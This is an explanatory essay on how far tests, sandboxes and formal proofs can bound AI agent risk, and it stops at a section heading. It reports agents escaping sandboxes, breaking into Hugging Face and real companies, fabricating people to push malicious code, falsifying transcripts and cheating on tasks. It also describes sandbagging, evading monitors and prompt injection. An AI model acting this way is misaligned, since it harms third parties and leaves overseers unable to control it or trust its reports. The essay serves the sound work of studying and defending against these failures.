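Two experiments suggest that a model's behavior in a test can depend more on what it takes the test to measure than on the fact that it is a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose lowered the rate.

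In the other experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added a sentence to a task's prompt identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, did so in 57% and 53%. This was a quick test of a single task, but it is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added sentence named what the benchmark measured.

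Both experiments measured conduct, so neither shows a model hiding an ability. Hsu and Arnesen's models also looked worse in tests than in use, the opposite of what we would expect from a model trying to appear safe. But both experiments show that a few words about a test's purpose can change its result a great deal. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks them, unless the testers have also trained the model to do well on the test.

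### Why a score is a floor

A test score that isn't inflated is a lower bound on a model's ability, because it shows what the model did under one set of conditions and the model may do better under different ones. An argument that the model can't do something uses the score as an upper bound, which requires also assuming that no prompt, tool or training method available to others would raise it much.

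A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to a task. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model scored 62.7% on this reasoning benchmark with a neutral harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. An evaluator who had only the neutral harness would have had no reason to suspect that the model could solve nearly the whole benchmark.

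Test results also depend on chance. After a model fails a task 100 times in a row, the binomial upper bound on its success rate is still about 3%. At that rate, someone who also tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If one success is enough to cause harm, testers need to make many more attempts than an attacker could.

A score can also be too high. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognized which web-research benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers. A score inflated this way isn't even a floor for the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. It could lead a developer to restrict a model for an ability it doesn't have, though it wouldn't make a ceiling falsely low.

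Developers usually allow for imperfect elicitation by adding a safety margin. A developer might treat a score of 60% as dangerous but add safeguards once a model reaches 40%. That 20-point margin has to cover any gain from better elicitation. For GPT-6 Astra, changing the harness alone added 37 points. A developer can estimate the margin from past gains of this kind, but the next one could be larger.

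### How quickly ceilings expire

Better tools can raise the ceiling for an existing model, and new models can raise it for the whole field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress across new models with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert takes. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI agents often need much less time for them than the experts do.

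In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow about tenfold in a year. At that pace, a developer's claim that no available model can do a certain kind of week-long task could become false by the next annual review.

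A time horizon isn't itself a ceiling. METR fits a curve to each model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With *t* for the length of a task and *h* for the time horizon, a curve of this type has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where β sets how steeply success declines. If β is 1, for example, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has a 10% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 243 hours, or about six working weeks. Few tests contain tasks that long, so this part of the curve is mostly extrapolation.

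The best models are hard to measure because when a model solves some of the hardest tasks in a test, the results no longer show where its ability ends (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a cautious ceiling would have to start from 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

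The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in them could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

A stable trend can be used to forecast when a ceiling will stop holding, though not precisely. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although it comes from different tasks. A developer who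 relied on these forecasts would have had to revise the retesting schedule twice in one year.

Some critics think these numbers greatly exaggerate what models can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. METR also notes that its tasks are unusually self-contained and that agents do worse on messier ones.

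If this is right, ceilings based on such tests are too high for most work, which errs on the safe side. But some dangerous tasks are more like the tests than like office work. For instance, an attempt to break into a computer either gains access or doesn't, so an agent can check its own progress. An average over everyday research tasks is a poor guide to skill at such tasks.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

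Many developers test a model for dangerous abilities to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. The results can also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a Google DeepMind paper, makes such a case about scheming, which means knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal the developer did not intend.

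The researchers tested two abilities that they believe scheming requires. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment. Stealth is its ability to reason about oversight and get around it. They argue that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to be capable of successful scheming, and they applied this argument to the latest Gemini models at the time. Testing prerequisites gives an early warning, because a model should pass these tests before it can carry out a full scheme.

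A low score on a test of situational awareness, however, may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has enough of it to hide it. A model without any situational awareness can't sandbag strategically, so the argument is strongest for weak models. It becomes less convincing as other evidence of awareness accumulates, such as the audit results for Claude Mythos 5.2. Redwood Research judged in its post that the models of the time were barely capable of the reasoning that sandbagging requires, but developers can no longer assume this.

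A capability test cannot set a ceiling on a skill if the model gets a perfect score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so a safety argument for the skills that benchmark tests has to rest on something other than inability. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports a test of conduct in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so in 48% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the test measures the model's behavior rather than its ability, so it supports a safety argument only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

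## How firmly does a sandbox limit an agent?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent is able or willing to do. If a machine has no connection to a customer database, no program on that machine can delete the customers' records, whether the program is a spreadsheet or a frontier model. Proving this limit doesn't require reading the model's weights, finding the most revealing prompt or working out which answers are likely, and the proof doesn't need to be longer for a larger model.

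The limits a sandbox places on an agent depend on assumptions about the environment. Most sandboxes consist of software, and some agents are very good at finding flaws in software. Unless someone has proved that a sandbox's boundary has no flaws, relying on it means assuming that the agent can't find one. Like other assumed limits on an agent's ability, this one can stop holding when a new model arrives.

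### What each kind of isolation assumes

Developers mostly use four kinds of isolation, often in combination.

| Isolation | How it works | What has to be free of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The agent's programs share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, which lets them see only certain files and processes | The kernel, the container software and its settings |
| Virtual machine | The agent gets a simulated computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor shares out the real hardware | The hypervisor, the simulated devices and the hardware |
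| Network filter | A gateway blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list | The filter, the list and every service on the list |
| Physical isolation | The machine has no cable or radio link to other machines | The hardware, and the judgment of the people who carry data in and out |

Containers are popular because they start quickly and run ordinary software, but they expose the kernel, usually Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 200 weaknesses in container systems, as well as advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which doesn't regard a container as a strong boundary on its own. The centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Large cloud providers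 typically use small virtual machines or something similar, while much open-source agent software relies on plain containers.

Physical isolation requires the fewest assumptions about software, but it removes most of the reasons for using an agent. The agent can't look anything up or install a tool, and a person has to carry its work to wherever someone needs it.

### What a proved boundary covers

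The seL4 kernel has roughly 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers to prove that it behaves exactly as specified. A computer checked every step of the proof, which extends to the binary code that the processor runs. The proof rules out classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its memory.

The seL4 documentation also lists theorems about isolation: integrity (no program can change data without permission), confidentiality (no program can read data without permission) and the separation of correctly configured components. These theorems cover every program that could run on the kernel, including one written by an agent that is better at breaking into computers than any person, so this part of a sandbox doesn't require assuming a limit on the agent's ability.

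The proof still has assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may remain in the handwritten low-level code, the startup code and the cache handling, all of which people have reviewed manually. The hardware also has to work as documented. Some devices can read and write memory directly, bypassing the kernel's checks, so the proof assumes that such devices are absent or trustworthy. The seL4 developers therefore still test the parts that the proof leaves out, and they test whether the specification matches what people expect.

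Configuration is a common source of trouble. If an administrator gives an agent permission to overwrite a file, even a flawless kernel will let the agent overwrite it. A verified kernel doesn't guarantee that the system built on it isolates anything. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, also warns that someone who downloads seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain configurations.

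The proof also doesn't cover people or the content of permitted messages. It establishes which programs may exchange data, but a kernel handles a status report and disastrous advice the same way.

### Escapes from containers with planted weaknesses

Most agents run in sandboxes without any such proof, so researchers test whether agents can get out. Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), built a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. In each of its 18 scenarios, the researchers planted a type of weakness that security experts had already documented. The agent knows its task is to escape, but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it reads a particular file outside its container.

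To keep the test safe, the container runs inside a virtual machine, which also holds the file. An agent that escapes the container is therefore still inside a second sandbox with no known weaknesses. During development, models found four unintended routes to the file, some of them through gaps in the virtual machine's setup, and the researchers had to close them.

In AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, experts rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need to escape. Scenarios at levels 1 and 2, which include common configuration mistakes, take less than half an hour, and the large models escaped from most of them. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model in the original tests succeeded at level 4 or 5. The paper estimates that the hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours.

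Models that came out within two months of the paper did much better. In this table, the percentages for the last four models are calculations from their numbers of failures, with five attempts at each scenario:

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
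| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

Some of the improvement comes from the larger token limit, because success rates rose steadily with the number of tokens. Even so, Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, less than five months after the release of Opus 4.5. In all 14 of its failed attempts, it crashed its own sandbox, which a real operator would probably notice.

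As in other capability tests, a low score may not mean a lack of ability. GPT-5.2 scored much lower than the older GPT-5, but in 92% of its failures it ended its attempt before reaching the token limit. Many attempts with the smaller token limit cost about $1, so an attacker could afford thousands.

These results don't show that agents can break out of a well-maintained sandbox. The weaknesses were planted and already known, nobody was monitoring the agents, and careful configuration and timely updates would remove most of the weaknesses. A separate test, Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, includes a standard container with no planted weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from it, but that is only one older model. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (April 2026) reported that Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment after a tester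 instructed it to try, then reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge.

### Which sandboxes failed in the summer of 2026?

In July and August 2026, it emerged that models from four developers had gone beyond what their cybersecurity tests allowed, in most cases by attacking real organizations. Several of these incidents happened in test environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for developers. Accounts of the incidents differ on whether any working sandbox failed. Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, uses the word "escape", while Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a statement in which Irregular rejects that word.

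The testers' and developers' own statements point to three different causes. The account of the Kimi K3 test run by the company Frontier Security comes from ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

| Test | Intended internet access | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test of its models | None, except for installing software through an internal service | Previously unknown flaws in that service |
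| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | None | Misconfiguration, which left the internet open |
| AISI's test of models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Open | Permitted channel |
| Frontier Security's test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | A short list of approved sites | Permitted channel, because an approved site held the test's answers |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Only the first row involves agents that broke through a boundary meant to stop them. In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service inside OpenAI's network that was connected to the internet (OpenAI, 2026). On July 8, agents used a previously unknown flaw in this service to get out. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models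 and data.

The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents sent the messages through the package service, which didn't keep its users' activity separate. They needed only the ordinary permissions for installing software, so this part of the isolation failed without a break-in.

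Other layers of defense worked for a while. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on July 9 and tried to reach the internet directly. Network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. On July 19, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to break out of a container and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

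OpenAI had tested and validated this sandbox, and neither it nor the service's maker had known of the flaws that let agents reach the internet. In that sense, the agents broke a working sandbox. A stricter reviewer could object that many separate tests shared one service and one set of credentials, and that a kernel with a known flaw was still in use. OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, and after an alert on June 27, the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI fixed the first set of flaws in early July and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found new flaws the next day.

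A verified kernel might have prevented the July 19 break-out, but it would not have prevented the one on July 8, because the sandbox was supposed to let the agents use the package service.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company rebuilt the affected systems and replaced the stolen credentials.

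OpenAI withdrew the internal model responsible for most of the attack and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported on August 26 that the largest planned training run was still on hold.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and most already had the secret answer that would earn a passing score. They believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answer, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this check worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

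### Test environments with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

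In four of these runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran the code in the hour or so before the library removed it, and the model used what it obtained to get into a security company's systems. In the sixth, an unreleased model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

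Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 12% chance of finding at least one of the six. But trying to open a web page from a test machine would have revealed the connection immediately. Limits in the environment have the practical advantage that people can often test them directly instead of waiting for a model to misbehave. Anthropic lists checks of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

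Searching transcripts afterwards was less reliable. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

In the assessment, Anthropic also judges the models more harshly than it did at first. It had initially treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, since the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation, but it now thinks they tended to dismiss evidence that they weren't. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So telling a model that it is isolated can't replace isolating it, and may give it an excuse to carry on if the isolation fails.

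OpenAI and Meta models had similar accidents at Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had broken into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) gives the same cause for Meta's incident. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter to Meta from US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The harm it did is unclear because Meta declined to give more details to the public radio station WUWM (2026).

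Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was unintentionally available and reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The company also argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers can use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model.

### What passes through a permitted channel

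In its test, AISI intentionally gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs between July 25 and 28, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it describes the margin of safety as narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert. None of the agents tried or needed to break out of the sandbox.

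A useful agent has to send something out of its sandbox, such as a web request, a change to a program or a reply to a colleague. Isolation can limit which channels exist for these outputs, but not the effects they have once they are outside.

A channel can be narrow enough to allow a worst-case bound. If an agent can answer a loan application only with "approve" or "reject", someone can examine both outcomes in advance, and the worse one is the worst case. A page of advice has too many possible versions to examine, and a filter for harmful replies would need a definition of harm, which verifiers also lack. Rules on individual tool calls can narrow some channels, but an agent that writes text or code still needs a wide one.

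An agent's advice can cause harm even if the agent never touches another system. Bonifield (2026) reports in The Verge article *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* that an agent gave a Meta employee inaccurate technical advice. As a result, other employees had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. A tighter sandbox around the agent would probably not have helped, because the harm came through a person who had their own access.

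Code raises the same problem. A company may keep a coding agent in a locked-down virtual machine and then run the agent's program on servers that hold customer data. The sandbox limits what the agent can do while it writes the program, but the program later has whatever access those servers give it, and a hidden flaw in the program could affect anything it can reach.

Even a short list of approved sites can give an agent too much access. In the Kimi K3 test, the approved sites were meant to let the model install and maintain software. One of them was GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the model found the benchmark's files and read the answers. Whoever writes such a list has to consider everything a site offers, not only the reason for including it.

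### Does adding layers help?

Defenders of sandboxes don't claim that any one barrier is perfect. OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping, independent controls, along with minimal access rights and constant testing. If each of two layers fails against one attack in 100, and the failures are independent, both layers fail against only one attack in 10,000. But if the layers share a component that one attack in 200 defeats, both fail at least that often.

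Running more agents makes it more likely that at least one will escape the sandbox. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be an 86% chance that at least one succeeded. With a shared message board, that agent could tell all the others how to get out.

Some evidence suggests that basic precautions work. Most escapes at the easier levels of SandboxEscapeBench depended on mistakes that a careful administrator would avoid. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. At OpenAI, the network controls stopped an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine, but only until it found another route.

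Detection can limit the damage after a boundary fails, but results so far are mixed. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the first unauthorized actions had taken place three days earlier. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it didn't run them on these tests, and it has since used the incident to improve how well they detect this kind of behavior.

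Monitors can also fail for the same reason as the model they watch. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to the same conclusion as the model, that the internet was a simulation. In Anthropic's tests, a new live monitor that can block actions reliably caught the behavior. Logs may not be fully trustworthy either. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them.

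After the incident, OpenAI required this research environment to use small virtual machines, blocked all outgoing traffic at first and removed the package service. These changes closed the routes the agents had used, but they also removed a convenient way to install software, and some research was still waiting for further upgrades in late August. OpenAI now also has its own models attack its isolation continuously. A successful attack reveals a flaw that OpenAI can fix, but if every attack fails, OpenAI learns only that those models didn't find a way out with the time and tools they had.

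## Do any of these bounds hold over a long run of actions?

Even a small risk at each action can make a failure likely over a long run. An agent may take thousands of actions inside its sandbox, so a bound on the risk of one action is of little use unless it also gives a meaningful bound for the whole run.

Suppose a developer has shown that each action has at most a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule. The simplest way to cover a run is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For 1,000 actions the sum is 100%, so the bound is vacuous. If the actions fail independently, each with a chance of 0.1%, the chance of at least one violation is

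1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To prove with the union bound that the chance of a violation over the whole run is at most 1%, the developer would have to show that the chance for each action is at most one in 100,000.

### Why steps are not independent

The average rate of violations per action doesn't determine how many runs contain one. For example, two agents could both average one violation per 1,000 actions. Agent A breaks a rule exactly once in every run of 1,000 actions, at an unpredictable moment, so 100% of its runs contain a violation. Agent B breaks a rule at every action in one run out of 1,000 and never in the others, so only 0.1% of its runs do. The union bound has to hold for both agents, which makes it loose for agent B. Agent B's failures have a common cause, such as a mistaken belief that the real internet is a simulation, which affects everything the agent does afterwards.

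The 63% figure is an upper limit even if the actions aren't independent, as long as the chance of a violation stays at or below 0.1% after every possible violation-free history. That condition is hard to establish because each action changes what the agent sees next. An agent that moves the wrong file may get an error message and try something more drastic to fix it. Tests usually begin from a clean state, so after 500 actions the agent may be in a situation that nobody tested.

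A first violation can also make others more likely. Suppose the chance of a violation is 0.1% per action until the first one and 50% per action after that. A run of 1,000 actions still has a 63% chance of containing at least one violation, but the expected number is about 184, compared with 1 if the chance had stayed at 0.1%.

Agents that work together can affect each other in a similar way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, the share that cheated again was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared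 with 2% of the others. Someone who measured the 2% rate and assumed that agents cheat independently would expect about five cheats among 256 agents, and could be far off.

### Certificates for whole conversations

Applying the binomial bound to complete runs avoids the problem, because only the runs have to be independent, not the steps within them. It also requires no more testing. Bounding the failure rate at 1% per run takes about 300 clean runs, or 300,000 actions if each run has 1,000. Bounding it at one in 100,000 per action takes the same number of clean actions.

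In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues applied this idea to conversations. They described a conversation as a random path through a graph that links questions with similar meanings. They sampled paths, had the model answer the questions, and calculated a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model they tested, the interval's lower limit reached 70%.

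*Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) does something similar for an agent's choice of tools. A simulated attacker adds tools with misleading descriptions and revises them after seeing what the agent picks. The certificate is a lower limit on how often the agent still chooses correctly. For attacks on both the search for candidate tools and the final choice, this limit fell below 20% after one round.

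Like other bounds from sampling, both certificates cover only conversations or attacks drawn in the same way as the samples.

### Measured failure rates

Current agents break rules far more often than once in 100,000 actions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

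If a company gave the best model 100 tasks, and the model had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each, there would be a 55% chance of at least one cheat. The company can't rely on the 55% figure, because the 0.8% is an average over 25 scenarios and not a bound. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same score. A user whose work resembled that scenario would face 25 times the average risk.

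The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a measured rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. More runs would narrow the interval, but it would still apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios and instructions. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a stricter prompt reduced cheating on 23 cybersecurity tasks from 33.0% to 8.5% across 22 models, but four of them cheated more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to one set of tests.

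### Following a controller through time

A proof can cover a long run if it follows the effects of each action into the next one. Engineers can do this for small neural controllers, which are networks that steer a machine by repeatedly reading its state and choosing an action. The proofs about the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu covered one piece of advice at a time and didn't show that the aircraft would miss each other. Closed-loop verification adds the aircraft's motion to the proof:

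1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose everything the controller could do from those states.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the machine could be in at the next control step.
4. Repeat from that new set.

These enclosures are called reachable sets. If none of them overlaps the unsafe region, no run from the starting set can become unsafe within the period covered.

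The bounds get looser here with each time step as well as with each layer. Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, and the controller always adds −x/2, so x halves at each step. After ten steps, x is within 0.001 of zero. But a verifier that uses plain intervals treats x and the correction as unrelated, so at the first step it adds a range of −0.5 to 0.5 to a range of −1 to 1. Its range grows by half at each step, and after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58. Practical tools avoid much of this growth by keeping formulas that link the current state to the starting state.

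*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark, VerticalCAS, is related to ACAS Xu and has nine networks of 100 hidden neurons each. Every second, the networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. In the benchmark, the pilot is descending towards another aircraft about 130 feet below, and the vertical gap has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds.

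| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration | Pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

Some violations are unavoidable whatever the networks advise. At 28.5 feet per second, even the strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity, is too weak to keep the gap above 100 feet. The proofs cover only these two ways of responding to the advice, but the full requirement covers every permitted response.

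A harder benchmark uses a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. Its state is 12 numbers for position, speed, tilt and rotation, and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updates the controls every 0.1 seconds. The drone can start up to 0.4 meters from a reference point in each direction, moving at up to 0.4 meters per second along each axis. It has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 meters within five seconds, or 50 control steps. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach, which builds on the methods of the verifier α,β-CROWN, took almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were 100 times narrower.

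More control steps make the proof harder. In another benchmark, a cart balances a pole for ten seconds with a new control action every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved that the pole settles upright, but only for a starting region 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most of the tools failed because the control steps were so frequent.

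Barrier functions can give a bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. A barrier function assigns a number to every state. The number must be at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and no step may take it from zero or below to above zero. A system that meets these conditions can never become unsafe. In the example where x halves at each step, suppose that x is unsafe beyond 2 in either direction. The function |x| − 2 is then a barrier function. It starts at −1 or lower, and it can't rise because halving x never increases |x|. The proof checks one arbitrary step, so it covers any number of steps. For a complicated system, it is hard to find such a function and to prove that no step can break the third condition.

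All these proofs rely on known equations that describe how the world behaves. The quadrotor's equations contain no wind, so the proof applies to a real drone only if the air is still. Another benchmark, about steering a simple vehicle, allows for a disturbance, but only up to a fixed size. No such equations exist for an agent on the internet, and any set that covered everything a web page might contain or a colleague might reply would be so large that it included disasters. The controllers are also tiny, with no more than 1,000 neurons each, and even at that size a benchmark about docking a spacecraft remains unsolved.

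### Rules on every tool call

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can refuse any call that breaks a fixed rule, even in situations nobody predicted. If the enforcement is sound, the chance of breaking that rule stays zero however many calls the agent makes. Such a rule works much like a barrier function, because it holds at every step whatever happened before.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses such rules against prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) illustrate CaMeL with the simple task of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and sending him the time of a meeting. CaMeL divides this task between three components.

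- The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a plan as a short program: read the messages, extract the address, send the meeting time.
- The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no access to tools.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the plan. It keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

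A malicious message might cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan, such as sending private files, because the privileged model never receives the message. A security policy can also stop the interpreter from sending anything to an address that came from an untrusted source.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee precisely. The agent's tool calls always stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, but can't create a new one. The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly and that the trusted information is trustworthy, but not that the quarantined model can recognize an attack.

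Agents seem to complete only slightly fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance as comparable with and without CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Some loss is hard to avoid because the privileged model has to write the plan without seeing the data, so it has trouble with a request like "do what this email asks", where the right steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read.

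### What fixed rules leave open

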